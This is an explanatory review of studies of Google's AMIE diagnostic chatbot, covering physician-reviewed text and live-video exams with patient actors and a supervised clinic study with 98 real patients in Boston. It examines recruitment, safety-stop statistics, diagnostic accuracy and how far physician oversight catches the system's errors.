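In all these exams, AMIE advised the patient directly, with no physician checking the advice. A physician can watch every chat live, as in the Boston clinic, but is then occupied for the whole chat. Vedadi and colleagues avoid this through what they call asynchronous oversight, in which the physician reviews the case later, before the patient receives any individual advice.

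They define such advice as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a drug, a test or a lifestyle change. AMIE's instructions forbid both. But a worried patient may press for an answer, and a model trained to be helpful may give one, so a second agent checks every message before the patient sees it and can rewrite it up to three times. When an actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, AMIE acknowledged the worry but declined to discuss specific possibilities.

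After the chat, AMIE writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient. The note has the four parts many physicians use: what the patient reported, any measurements or observations, the likely diagnoses, and the plan. The physician reads the note alongside the transcript, edits it if necessary, and either sends the message or opts for a follow-up consultation.

The exam had 60 cases. Twenty early-career PCPs took histories under the same rules as AMIE. So did a group of ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants, who often work with a physician's oversight. Twenty PCPs with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them. Another 19 PCPs judged the outcome. The table gives the main results from Vedadi and colleagues.

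| Share of cases | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career PCPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No individual advice during the chat | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis first on the list (automatic marking) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewing physician approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after the review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

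The first row depends on what counts as individual advice, which is not always clear. In one of the doubtful cases, AMIE had suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. The evaluators found that AMIE had definitely given individual advice in none of its cases, compared with 5% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 15% for the PCPs. But only one evaluator judged each chat. When three people had labelled messages from earlier AMIE conversations, they agreed on only 80% of them.

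None of the clinicians had trained for this way of working. Physicians in particular learn to connect each question with a possible diagnosis and to tell the patient what they think, so a rule against doing so may have disrupted their reasoning. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the professions or judge how well these clinicians work in practice.

When physicians reviewed AMIE's diagnoses, their edits improved them in fewer than 7% of cases and made them worse in 21.7%. Edits improved the clinicians' diagnoses more often, perhaps because there was more to correct. In 43.3% of cases, the evaluators thought the physician had not edited the message to the patient appropriately.

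AMIE's notes contained invented or misremembered details about as often as the clinicians' did, and the reviewing physicians corrected them in the examples that Vedadi and colleagues examined. In one case, AMIE missed that the patient had pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely. The physicians also added warnings and referrals to more urgent care, which the marking scheme may not have fully credited. They had received no special training, and several said in interviews that they needed better ways to contact the patient or escalate the case.

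A clinic that adopted this arrangement could not assume that a physician's approval improved the advice. It would have to test the reviewers as well as AMIE, and give the reviewers enough time. Reviewing a case from AMIE took about 60% as long as a complete typed consultation by a PCP in the 2024 exam. But PCPs seldom see patients by typing, so the time saved compared with an ordinary visit is unknown. AMIE's notes were also much longer than the clinicians', and the physicians found them hard to review.

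### Live video

Nagda and colleagues' video study addressed the main objection to the 2024 exam, that the physicians had to type. Palepu (2026) announced the study on 11 August 2026 in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*. By then AMIE had used text chat with real patients, but video only with actors.

A system that talks by video has to answer quickly, which leaves little time for reasoning. Nagda and colleagues divided the work among three agents. One speaks and processes only the last five seconds of video. Another plans what to ask or examine next. The third processes a longer stretch of video and keeps a list of observations, so AMIE can still take account of a cough from the start of the call. In automated tests, AMIE took 2.6 seconds on average to reply, compared with 21.4 seconds for an earlier Google system that ran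 its steps in sequence.

The exam had 100 cases, including some in which the complaint had already gone away. Each was played three times: with AMIE on video, with AMIE by text, and with one of ten American PCPs on video. The PCPs kept their cameras off because AMIE has no face. Twenty other PCPs marked the consultations using a 20-point checklist for each case.

AMIE scored 83% on the checklists and the PCPs scored 68%. It put the correct diagnosis first in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the PCPs, but the difference in top-3 accuracy was not significant. AMIE also scored higher for history taking, with 86% against 78%. It had shown no advantage in gathering information in the 2024 exam, which used a different measure. Consultations lasted about nine minutes with both AMIE and the PCPs.

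The typing objection is stronger for bedside manner than for diagnosis. On video, the actors still preferred AMIE for assessing and explaining their condition, but they slightly preferred the PCPs for building rapport. The difference in empathy, which had been significant in 2024, was no longer significant. The two exams used different models, physicians and cases, so this is only a rough comparison, but it fits the suspicion that some of AMIE's earlier lead in empathy came from its long, quickly written replies. The PCPs had their cameras off and might have done even better with them on.

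The widest gap on the checklists was in observing and examining the patient, where AMIE scored 74% and the PCPs 47%. AMIE asked patients to move a joint or press on their abdomen, while the PCPs often just asked questions. Nagda and colleagues suggest that physicians are used to leaving examinations for in-person visits, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the extra examination steps are worth the patient's effort. The text version of AMIE, which could not see the patient, was about as accurate in its diagnoses and proposed equally appropriate plans, and it lost points mainly for the examination.

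AMIE also misses many visual signs. In automated tests with short clips, it passed only 3% of the tests on nystagmus, an involuntary eye movement that can be a sign of neurological disease. It scored 24% on tremor and 29% on mood and facial expression. During the exam, one patient moved the left knee instead of the right, and AMIE did not detect the mistake. Evaluators also found that it sometimes failed to warn patients about danger signs. Because AMIE speaks only in turn, it can't interrupt a patient who is doing a movement incorrectly.

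Actors limit a video exam more than a typed one because they can report any symptom in a chat but have to show it on camera. Nagda and colleagues left out skin diseases and other conditions with visible signs that actors can't imitate. They also had trouble recruiting older actors, although the severe heart and lung diseases in some of the cases mostly affect older people. Older patients are more likely to have several illnesses at once, to hear or see poorly, and to struggle with a video call. The researchers consider tests with such patients an essential next step and say the video version is not ready for clinical use.

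## Setting up and running the clinic study

AMIE interviewed its first real patients in April 2025, more than a year before Google presented the video version. They were patients of Healthcare Associates, a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. The practice has about 40,000 patients, 56 attending physicians, 110 residents (doctors still in training) and 15 nurse practitioners. Every patient in the study had booked what the practice calls an urgent care visit, which is a primary care appointment for a new complaint, such as a rash or back pain, that does not need an emergency room.

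### One patient's path through the study

Each day, a research coordinator looked through the bookings for eligible patients and sent them an information sheet about the risks through the practice's online portal, with an assurance that refusing would not affect their care. The research team then telephoned them, and those who agreed signed an electronic consent form and arranged a time for the chat. According to Brodeur and colleagues, patients received $25 for the chat and could earn another $25 by giving an interview. Recruitment was slower than expected, so the researchers raised the payments to $50 midway through the study.

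Before the chat, the patient filled in a survey about age, ethnicity, confidence with medical forms and technology, use of chatbots, and attitudes to AI. The researchers repeated the questions about AI after the chat and after the appointment to see whether the patient's opinion had changed.

The chat took place up to five days before the appointment. The patient joined a video call on a computer, shared the screen with a physician known as the AI supervisor, and opened AMIE through a secure web link. Seven of the hospital's internists, who specialize in adult medicine, shared the supervisor role. Once the chat began, the supervisor's camera and microphone were off, but the patient knew that a physician was reading every message.

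Near the end of the chat, AMIE presented possible diagnoses. The supervisor then spoke to the patient on the same call, discussed any concerns and corrected any errors AMIE had made. Patients rated the chat only after this debrief, so their ratings may partly reflect the supervisor's explanations.

The patient then had the appointment as planned, in person or by telehealth. The PCP, who was never the patient's AI supervisor, was supposed to have AMIE's summary and the full transcript by then. Patients did not always see their regular PCP, since any PCP with a free appointment might take the visit. When the PCP was a resident, an attending physician oversaw the final plan. The researchers sent the transcript only to the resident because they could not predict which of several attending physicians the resident would consult.

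Eight weeks later, three internists read the patient's medical record, including later test results and specialists' notes, and decided on the most reasonable final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's output. Eight other internists rated the chats, diagnoses and plans, and three of them rated each case. Some of the eight had also been AI supervisors, but they did not rate chats they had supervised. Hospital staff removed names and other identifying details by hand before Google received any transcripts for analysis.

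### What the patient and the PCP could see

Patients saw AMIE's possible diagnoses in the chat, and PCPs saw them in the transcript. Neither group saw AMIE's management plan for each case, which was stored separately so the researchers could compare it with the PCP's plan. The researchers also withheld AMIE's reasoning notes from the PCPs, mainly because the notes were too long to read before a visit.

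PCPs may still have seen some of AMIE's management advice, because patients could ask AMIE about next steps to discuss with the PCP, and the transcript included its answers. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, a news report on the Lancet version, also describes a list of possible diagnoses for every patient and next steps for some.

The researchers registered the study in advance on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register of medical studies (NCT06911398), so readers can check whether the plan changed later. The entry, reproduced on the trials website Syfrah (2025), lists the quality of AMIE's "diagnostic and management plans" among the things to investigate. AMIE was to generate these plans afterwards, and they would "not be shared with the patient or physician".

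The researchers withheld the management plans but showed the possible diagnoses to both the patient and the PCP. The registration entry may refer only to a formal assessment written after the chat, not to possibilities AMIE raised during it. But the PCP's document included AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, which a reader of the registration would not have expected. Brodeur and colleagues do not discuss the difference.

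Showing patients AMIE's list of diagnoses made the study a harder test of safety, because such a list can frighten or wrongly reassure them. It also made AMIE's diagnoses harder to compare with those of the PCPs, who might have taken ideas from the list.

The researchers also waited eight weeks to review patients' charts, although the registration allows up to four for assessing diagnostic accuracy. The longer wait probably made the final diagnosis more reliable, since patients had more time to get test results and see specialists.

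Otherwise, the published study matches the registration. The primary outcomes, the measures the researchers had named as most important, were the number of chats supervisors stopped, the quality of the conversations, and the opinions of patients and PCPs. Diagnostic accuracy, which features prominently in news coverage, was a secondary outcome.

### The version of AMIE in the clinic

The researchers adapted the instructions from Saab and colleagues' version of AMIE for the clinic, using clinicians' feedback and practice conversations with simulated patients. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro without medical fine-tuning and switched on its "thinking" mode, in which it works through a problem before replying.

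AMIE now had five phases instead of the earlier version's three: intake, history taking, diagnostic validation, assessment and wrap-up. The diagnostic validation phase, in which AMIE asked questions to test the likely diagnoses, was separate from the presentation of the results. AMIE could also revise its assessment in some cases during the wrap-up, which partly addresses the risk that Saab and colleagues saw in a fixed order.

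The clinic version had less information than the version Saab and colleagues tested, because patients could not send photographs or documents. Thirteen of the 98 patients in the final analysis had a diagnosis in the category of skin lesions, rashes and bites, and AMIE had to rely on their written descriptions. It also had no access to medical records, so patients had to type in past illnesses and medicines that the practice might already have on file.

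### Choosing the patients

The researchers limited the study to adults with a single new complaint who, in the judgement of the practice's triage staff, did not need emergency treatment. This reduced the risk that someone having a heart attack would spend time typing to a chatbot. It also meant that the study could not test whether AMIE would recognise such an emergency and send the patient to hospital.

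Participants had to be existing patients of the practice, have English listed as their primary language, and use the online portal. The study's registration also excluded follow-up visits and first visits to join the practice.

The researchers also excluded patients known to be pregnant, because of restrictions from the hospital's ethics board. They excluded mental health complaints because nobody had tested AMIE on psychiatric cases, even with actors.

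These exclusions were harder to apply than they would be in an exam with written cases. Two patients reached the chat before it emerged that one had a pregnancy-related concern and the other a mental health concern. In both cases, the reason for the visit in the medical record differed from what the patient wanted to discuss. A clinic that wanted to keep AMIE away from such subjects could not rely on the booking, so AMIE or a supervisor would have to detect them during the conversation.

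Patients also had to use a laptop or desktop computer instead of a phone so that the supervisor could see their screen during the video call. AMIE itself did not require a laptop or desktop. The rule excluded anyone who had only a phone, and Brodeur and colleagues say it was often a barrier.

### The pilot and the stop criteria

The researchers began with ten patients and five attending physicians, then paused recruitment as planned. During the pause, hospital staff reviewed all the data, including the chat transcripts, and checked that the supervision was working. They found no reason to change the protocol and resumed the study.

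Starting with a small group limited how many patients could be harmed if the supervision failed, but it gave little information about uncommon problems. A fault that occurs in one chat in ten has about a one-in-three chance of not appearing in the first ten chats.

The supervisors had training in when to interrupt. They were to stop a chat if any of these four criteria applied:

1. There was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or somebody else.
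2. The patient showed significant emotional distress related to the conversation with AMIE.
3. The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm.
4. The patient explicitly asked to end the session.

Potential clinical harm is the broadest criterion and depends most on judgment. Brodeur and colleagues left it flexible because they could not list every dangerous thing AMIE might say. This flexibility means two careful physicians could disagree about whether to stop the same chat, and only one supervisor watched each patient. No supervisor stopped a chat under any of the four criteria.

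The researchers planned to stop recruiting after 100 completed chats or 200 consents, whichever came first. They chose these numbers because the practice could manage them and because the earlier studies with actors were similar in size. They did not base the numbers on how many patients it would take to detect a particular risk.

### From 1,452 visits to 98 patients

Patients scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits at the practice during the study period. The table shows how many people reached each stage, using the counts from Brodeur and colleagues.

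| Stage | Number | Share of the 1,452 visits | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed by phone | 140 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Completed the consent form | 120 | 8.3% | 85.7% |
| Began the chat | 114 | 7.9% | 95.0% |
| Completed the chat | 100 | 6.9% | 87.7% |
| Also attended the appointment and entered the analysis | 98 | 6.7% | 98.0% |

Brodeur and colleagues write that the study enrolled "approximately 10%" of all urgent care visits. That figure matches only the 140 patients who agreed by phone, 20 of whom never completed the consent form. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), reporting on the Lancet version, counts 114 patients as enrolled, or about 8% of visits. About 7% completed the chat.

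The 1,452 visits include patients who were not eligible, and the researchers do not report how many eligible patients were invited, only that 140 agreed. These percentages therefore do not measure how willing patients were to talk to AMIE, and readers cannot tell whether most of those invited refused.

The 87.7% completion rate leaves out patients who dropped out before the chat. Of the 140 patients who agreed by phone to take part, 71% completed the chat. The lower figure may be more useful to a clinic planning to offer AMIE, although the research paperwork, rather than the chatbot, may have put off some of the patients who dropped out.

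Fourteen patients began the chat but did not complete it as the study required. Seven had technical problems or departed from the protocol, five encountered system failures, and two had the pregnancy and mental health concerns described above.

Two more completed the chat but missed the appointment. One had a telehealth visit booked but was outside Massachusetts that day, so the practice had to cancel it under state law. The other's symptoms had cleared up. Both later saw their PCP, and the researchers found no harm from the missed visits.

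The remaining 98 patients resembled the practice's other urgent care patients in gender and ethnicity. Women made up 68% of the participants and 74% of all urgent care visits, while white patients made up 49% of the participants and 52% of visits. Black patients made up 26% of the participants.

Participants differed from the practice's usual urgent care patients mainly in age. More than half of urgent care visits were by patients over 60, whereas only 39% of participants said they were 50 or older. Another 10% did not give their age, but even if all of them were 50 or older, the participants would still be younger overall.

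Their medical problems also differed from those at new urgent care visits generally. Back and neck pain accounted for 12% of the participants' diagnoses, compared with 5% at those visits. Rare or complex conditions and others that did not fit a named category made up 8%, compared with 20.5%. No participant had a metabolic or hormonal diagnosis, a category that accounted for 6.4% of urgent care visits.

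Brodeur and colleagues take the broad demographic match as a sign that the findings may apply to other patients. That is plausible for gender and ethnicity at this practice, but much less so for older people with several illnesses. Their histories are likely to take the longest, and a mistake about their medicines could matter most.

Among the participants, 37% used a chatbot several times a week, while 38% used one less than once a month or never. Almost a quarter had already asked a chatbot about their own health.

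### Problems that the actors had not revealed

Many patients needed help getting started. They had to log in with a username and password created for the study, then give the browser permission to use the microphone and share the screen. In interviews, the supervisors described these steps as the main barriers, and some had to guide patients through them during the call. Once connected, patients usually managed the conversation without help.

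Brodeur and colleagues say that device problems prevented roughly 7% of enrolled patients from completing the study. The seven patients with technical problems or protocol deviations were 6% of the 114 who began. Including the five system failures brings the total to 12 patients, or 10.5%. Even this probably understates how often technology would cause problems, because the researchers had excluded people without a suitable computer.

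Some of these obstacles came from the research arrangements. Without live supervision, patients would not need to share their screens, and a clinic could let them use phones and their usual portal login. But the clinic would then need another way to protect them, such as a physician's review afterwards, which Vedadi and colleagues tested with actors.

Supervisors noticed that older patients often took a long time, partly because they typed slowly and partly because they had more medicines and past illnesses to describe. The actors in the 2024 exam had a 20-minute limit, and most of them worked or studied in medicine. Letting patients speak would remove the need to type, and access to their medical records could reduce the number of questions they have to answer.

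AMIE also became slow after the first 50 chats, when the research system ran short of computing power and patients had to wait too long for replies. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a faster model from the same family, and the delays fell.

The researchers expected changing the model to cause only a minimal loss of quality. That may be right, but the main results combine patients seen before and after the change, so they describe the average performance of two systems. The ten-patient pilot had tested only the first model. A clinic that had approved AMIE after such a pilot would have to decide whether a change of model required another pilot.

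Getting the notes to the PCP was perhaps the most important practical problem, since an interview before the visit can help the PCP prepare only if the PCP reads it. AMIE was not connected to the practice's medical records system, so research staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it to the PCP, which took time.

PCPs returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits. In 16 of those surveys (27%), they said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary beforehand. In the other 44, they confirmed reading at least some of the material, which covers 45% of all visits. It is unknown whether PCPs read the material before the 38 visits without a survey. If they always did, the share would be 84%.

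Some PCPs who did read the email found its timing inefficient. It arrived outside the time they normally set aside to prepare for appointments, so they reviewed the same patient more than once. Brodeur and colleagues expect a direct connection to the medical records system to speed up delivery. But that would not give PCPs more time to read, and a short summary may be more useful to them than a full transcript.

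The researchers also had trouble collecting opinions. They had planned to interview patients after both the chat and the appointment, but so many dropped out that the researchers began holding the interviews straight after the chat. Patients interviewed then could not say whether AMIE had helped at the appointment. The researchers interviewed 20 patients, five of the seven supervisors and the ten PCPs who had seen the most participants.

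### Funding and competing interests

Alphabet or one of its subsidiaries paid for this study too. MedPath's copy of the registration, *AMIE's Clinical Conversational Abilities in an Urgent Care Setting*, lists Beth Israel Deaconess as the lead sponsor. On ClinicalTrials.gov, the lead sponsor is the organisation responsible for the study, which may not be the one that paid for it. The authors came from Google and the hospital, and the Google employees may own Alphabet stock.

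Adam Rodman, an internist at the hospital and one of the study's leaders, was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study period. He was also one of the three physicians who decided the final diagnoses and one of the two who then judged whether AMIE had listed them. The eight physicians who rated the conversations and plans were also among the paper's authors.

To limit bias, the researchers hid AMIE's output from the panel that decided the final diagnoses and disguised which plans came from AMIE and which from PCPs. But the physicians who rated the conversations knew the conversations were AMIE's, because there were no others to rate. Independent physicians would need the transcripts to check those ratings, but according to Syfrah's copy of the registration, the researchers will not share individual patients' data.

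## What the safety result shows

The study's main safety outcome was the number of chats that supervisors stopped, and they stopped none. Brodeur and colleagues report this as zero in 100 completed chats. But a chat that a supervisor stopped might not have counted as completed, so the 114 chats that patients began are a better denominator. Supervisors stopped none of the 14 unfinished chats for safety reasons, so the result is zero in 114.

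### What the supervisors said to patients

Supervisors could also speak to a patient without stopping the chat. The preprint lists three occasions when they did so, during the chat or at the end:

- One supervisor clarified a patient's symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have.
- Another explained in what circumstances the patient should seek emergency care.
- A third corrected AMIE, which had told a patient that the date of a past operation was still to come.

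AMIE may have made the date error because it did not know the current date. Its base model's training data ended in January 2025 and the study began in April, so it could have mistaken a recent operation for a future one. Errors about time are common in such systems. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*. Physicians who examined the remaining errors traced 64 to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or time rather than gaps in medical knowledge.

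Such a mistake can matter because a swollen leg is more likely to mean a blood clot if the patient has just had surgery. The mistake is also easy to catch, since patients know whether they have had their operation.

News reports on the Lancet version give higher numbers. Hits Radio reports that AMIE made something up in one conversation and that five conversations needed extra clinical information. Yesil (2026), in *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits*, says the supervising clinicians added this information. Live Well News puts the total at "as many as six" chats, presumably because the made-up statement may have been in one of those five.

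The made-up statement is probably the surgery date. If so, the number of corrections is the same in both versions, and the additions rose from two to five. The researchers may have counted smaller additions the second time, but the news reports do not explain the change. The best available figure is therefore three to six chats in about 100. Five additions are too few to call "frequent", as Yesil does.

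In the preprint, two of the three remarks concerned possible emergencies. So the supervisors themselves did some of the work of keeping patients safe in the cases where a mistake by AMIE could do the most harm.

A count of stopped chats leaves out some harm. Hits Radio reports that a doctor later rated one other chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer and the patient became anxious. This is probably the one case that a PCP rated that way in the preprint's surveys, where PCPs had read AMIE's notes before 44 visits. Significant distress was one of the criteria for stopping a chat, so the anxiety may have been milder or may have developed after the chat. Cancer may also have been a reasonable possibility to mention.

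### How much 100 chats can rule out

Having no safety stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, using the usual one-sided 95% bound. This assumes that the chats are independent and that each has the same probability *p* of a safety stop. The probability of seeing no stops in 100 chats is then (1 − *p*)^100, which is just under 5% when *p* is 3%. Dividing three by the number of event-free chats gives approximately the same bound.

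The table applies the same formula to rarer events.

| True rate | Chance of seeing none in 100 chats | Event-free chats needed to rule out this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 4.8% | 99 |
| 1 in 100 | 36.6% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.5% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% | 29,956 |

A study of this size would thus have about a nine in ten chance of missing a problem that occurs once in 1,000 chats. If AMIE had chatted with a patient before each of the practice's 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, a 3% rate would have meant about 44 stopped chats, and a rate of one in 1,000 would have meant one or two.

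Using all 114 chats lowers the upper limit only slightly, to 2.6%. The change of base model after the first 50 chats matters more. If the two models are not equally safe, the upper limit for each must be calculated from only about 50 event-free chats, which makes it almost 6%.

Brodeur and colleagues call their sample adequate for measuring safety and feasibility. It is large enough to show that physicians seldom need to stop a chat with AMIE, but far too small to rule out a rare but serious harm. That would take about 3,000 chats without such a harm. Studies approaching that size are possible. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* reports that a Chinese trial of another intake chatbot, PreA, randomized 2,138 people, though not all of them used the chatbot.

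These calculations also concern the rate of stopped chats, which may differ from the rate of dangerous ones. If supervisors would notice only half of the dangerous chats, the data would be compatible with up to about 6% of chats being dangerous. The upper limit therefore depends on how good the supervisors were at spotting dangerous chats, which is harder to establish than the number of chats.

### The conditions behind the result

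The result applies to non-emergency patients without known pregnancies or mental health complaints. Each of them had an appointment within five days and spoke to the supervisor straight after the chat. If AMIE had wrongly reassured someone, two clinicians would have had a chance to correct the mistake.

Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study cannot show how safe the approach would be without such close supervision. A clinic that removed the supervisor would still have the appointment as a safeguard, but someone using a similar chatbot at home, with no appointment, would have neither.

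#### Emergencies

None of the patients went on to emergency care, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that no one has studied whether AMIE can handle an emergency with a real patient. A chatbot that never told anyone to go to hospital could have had the same safety record. The result is at most weak evidence that AMIE does not send people to the emergency room unnecessarily.

The researchers add that AMIE has been trained to suggest immediate action, such as an emergency room visit. But they cite studies with patient actors that tested earlier versions built on different models, so the clinic version's behaviour in an emergency needs to be tested separately.

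Triage before the chat would not remove the need for a supervisor. A patient's condition can worsen between booking and chatting, and two patients in this study had a different concern from the one in their booking. Brodeur and colleagues also cite recent work suggesting that chatbots without human oversight may underestimate how urgently people need care. In interviews, the supervisors raised concerns that triage might be inaccurate in urgent cases and that AMIE might reinforce a patient's health anxiety.

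#### Patients who knew that a doctor was watching

People often behave differently when they know someone is watching them, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Brodeur and colleagues accept that this may have improved the results, since patients knew that a physician was reading along. They think patients were less likely to challenge AMIE with material from the internet, and such challenges can make a language model's answers less safe.

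Observation could have affected the stop criteria in other ways. A worried patient who expects to talk to a doctor in a few minutes has less reason to become distressed or end the chat. Patients may also have avoided asking AMIE whether they could skip the appointment or take a leftover medicine, since a doctor would see the question. Bad advice on such questions could do harm, and patients would probably ask them more often if nobody were watching.

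The effect could also have made AMIE's task harder. Some people find it difficult to discuss alcohol or sex in front of a doctor, and AMIE cannot consider what they leave out. The study had no unobserved chats for comparison, so the size of either effect is unknown.

### Would the supervisors have noticed a subtle error?

Brodeur and colleagues argue that the result is informative because the stop criteria were broad and a physician watched all of every chat. AMIE also had a riskier task than many earlier chatbots tested with patients, because it suggested possible diagnoses as well as collecting information. The researchers point out that other closely supervised studies have also reported low intervention rates.

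The safety result is good evidence against frequent and obvious dangers. If AMIE had regularly given alarming advice or upset patients, at least one of the seven supervisors would very probably have stopped a chat.

The safety result is weaker evidence about less obvious problems, partly because a supervisor who noticed a mistake could let the chat continue and correct it a few minutes later, in the conversation that followed. The broad stopping criteria may therefore have captured only problems that could not wait. This makes the supervisors' remarks to patients a more sensitive measure of AMIE's errors than the number of stops.

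Even the remarks include only what a supervisor noticed, and in a live chat a gap is harder to notice than a false statement. The physicians who later rated the chats gave unfavourable marks for coverage of past illnesses in two cases, medicines in one and family history in four. None of the three remarks in the preprint filled in a missing illness or medicine, though some of those added in the Lancet version may have done so. An incomplete history is often harmless, but overlooking a blood thinner can be dangerous.

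In 10 of the 98 cases analysed, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses did not include the one that the reviewers settled on eight weeks later. A supervisor reading a plausible list could not have known what later tests would show. The appointment was the main protection against this kind of error.

Physician review is not necessarily reliable either. In Vedadi and colleagues' exam with patient actors, physicians who edited AMIE's diagnoses made them worse more often than better. Reviewing cases afterwards is a different task from watching for danger, but the result is a reason to measure how well supervisors perform.

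To test directly whether supervisors catch errors, researchers could plant errors in some transcripts of real chats, for instance by adding a wrong dose or removing a warning about when to seek help. Supervisors would watch a mix of altered and unaltered chats at normal speed, without knowing which were which. Researchers could then use the share of planted errors caught to judge how much weight to give a record of zero stops, and use the unaltered chats to measure how often supervisors raised false alarms. The test would need to be fairly large, because even if supervisors caught all of 30 planted errors, they might still miss up to about 10% of such errors in general.

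The closest check that Brodeur and colleagues describe is the review of transcripts after the ten-patient pilot. Rereading can reveal errors that a supervisor missed, but ten chats may contain few or none. A second physician independently watching some of the later chats would have given a better idea of how often one supervisor misses what another sees.

The researchers could also look for harm directly by counting unplanned emergency visits and hospital stays in the weeks after the chat. The count would be hard to interpret without a comparison group of similar patients who had not used AMIE, because some patients would get worse anyway.

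The conclusions in the Lancet version are more cautious than those in the preprint, and their wording fits the data better. The preprint states that the study "establishes" that such conversations before urgent care visits are safe and feasible at a busy practice. In the Lancet version, as Hits Radio quotes it, the researchers write that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

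### What real patients added to the simulations

In an exam with patient actors, specialists can judge whether what AMIE says would have been dangerous for a real patient. But an actor has no illness for bad advice to worsen, and little reason to be frightened on hearing that a lump might be cancer. Two of the four stop criteria, significant distress and a request to end the session, therefore mean little in such an exam.

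In Boston, 100 people with real complaints talked to AMIE about what might be wrong with them. None asked to stop, and none became so distressed that a supervisor ended the chat. Chats with actors could not have provided this evidence. The only specific account of possible harm from the study concerns a patient's reaction to the possibility of cancer, which an actor could not have shown either.

Simulation remains the better way to study emergencies and rare errors. Researchers should not keep a patient with a suspected heart attack typing to a chatbot, but an actor can play that patient as often as necessary. Language models playing patients can also produce the thousands of conversations needed to look for uncommon mistakes, although they cannot show how often those mistakes would occur with real people. Researchers would have to test the same version of AMIE that the clinic intends to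 use, and repeat the tests whenever the base model changes.

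## How AMIE's diagnoses and plans compared with the doctors'

The AI supervisors watched only for danger. Brodeur and colleagues assessed AMIE's medical judgement after the appointments. They checked how often AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the patient's final diagnosis, and had physicians rate AMIE's lists and management plans alongside the PCPs'. Only the ratings can be used to compare AMIE with the doctors, because the study gives no accuracy score for the PCPs.

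### Scoring AMIE's list

Rodman and Jacob Koshy scored AMIE's lists against the final diagnoses. Both had been on the panel that decided those diagnoses from the medical records.

The two physicians separately scored the list of possible diagnoses for every case from 1 to 5 on the Bond/Graber scale, then discussed any disagreements. A list scores 5 if it includes the actual diagnosis and 4 if it includes something "very close, but not exact". The researchers counted both scores as correct and noted where the diagnosis appeared on the list.

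AMIE's list scored 5, an exact match, in 80 of 98 cases (82%) and 4 in another eight, so it was correct in 88 cases, or 90%. Of the other ten lists, eight scored 3, one scored 2 and one scored 1.

| Where the final diagnosis appeared | Cases (of 98) | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First on the list | 55 | 56.1% | 46–66% |
| In the first two | 68 | 69.4% | 60–78% |
| In the first three | 73 | 74.5% | 65–82% |
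| In the first five | 83 | 84.7% | 76–90% |
| In the first seven | 88 | 89.8% | 82–94% |

The intervals, calculated by the Wilson method, allow for the small number of patients but not for mistakes in the final diagnoses.

Hits Radio reports that AMIE's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases, while Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam also give a figure of 90%. The figures differ because they count different numbers of entries on AMIE's list. A PCP can use a list of seven as a reminder of what to rule out, but a patient may pay most attention to the first entry, which did not match the final diagnosis in 43 cases.

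### Diagnoses with and without a test

A laboratory result, scan or other test confirmed the final diagnosis in 46 of the 98 cases. The study's subgroup sizes imply that a specialist had helped to make the diagnosis in 17 of the other 52. In the remaining 35, the panel had only the PCP's presumptive diagnosis, made without further testing.

Many urgent care complaints clear up by themselves, so the patient has no reason to come back and nobody finds out whether the PCP's diagnosis was right. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that an unconfirmed diagnosis is a less reliable standard than one that a test or a specialist has confirmed.

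AMIE's accuracy was high in the 46 tested cases and tended to be higher in the 52 others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The groups were so small that, for the diagnosis AMIE put first, a gap of less than about 20 percentage points would not have reached significance.

AMIE missed the right diagnosis in ten cases overall, so its list must have included it in at least 36 of the 46 tested cases, or 78%. This is the study's firmest accuracy result because it depends least on one doctor's opinion.

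AMIE may have done better in the cases where no tests were done because they were easier. If a PCP can recognise a condition without a test, AMIE may be able to recognise it from the patient's description. But a diagnosis that took several tests and a referral relied on information that did not exist when AMIE chatted with the patient.

But the PCP may also have got the diagnosis from AMIE. Suppose AMIE suggests a strained muscle, and the PCP sees no reason to disagree and writes "strained muscle" in the record. Eight weeks later, the panel finds nothing to contradict this and accepts it as the final diagnosis. The study then counts AMIE's diagnosis as correct, though nobody has checked it independently. Hiding AMIE's output from the panel does not prevent this, because the PCP had already seen it.

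Nobody knows how often this happened. PCPs confirmed reading AMIE's notes before only 44 visits, but patients had also seen the list and could have mentioned it. The tested cases could also be affected, since AMIE's list may have influenced which tests the PCP ordered. A later study could easily reduce the problem by having PCPs write down their own diagnosis before they open AMIE's notes, though patients could still tell them what AMIE had said.

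### Disguising who wrote the plans

To compare AMIE with the PCPs, the researchers used the median, or middle, of the three raters' scores for each case. The panel that had decided the final diagnoses also extracted the PCPs' lists and plans from the medical records. Doctors may not write down every possibility they consider, so these lists may be incomplete.

AMIE usually listed more diagnoses than the PCP, so raters could have guessed which list was AMIE's. To prevent this, the researchers cut the longer list in each case to the length of the shorter one. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite both plans in the style of a chatbot, with headings for diagnostic, treatment and follow-up steps. The raters then saw the two versions in random order.

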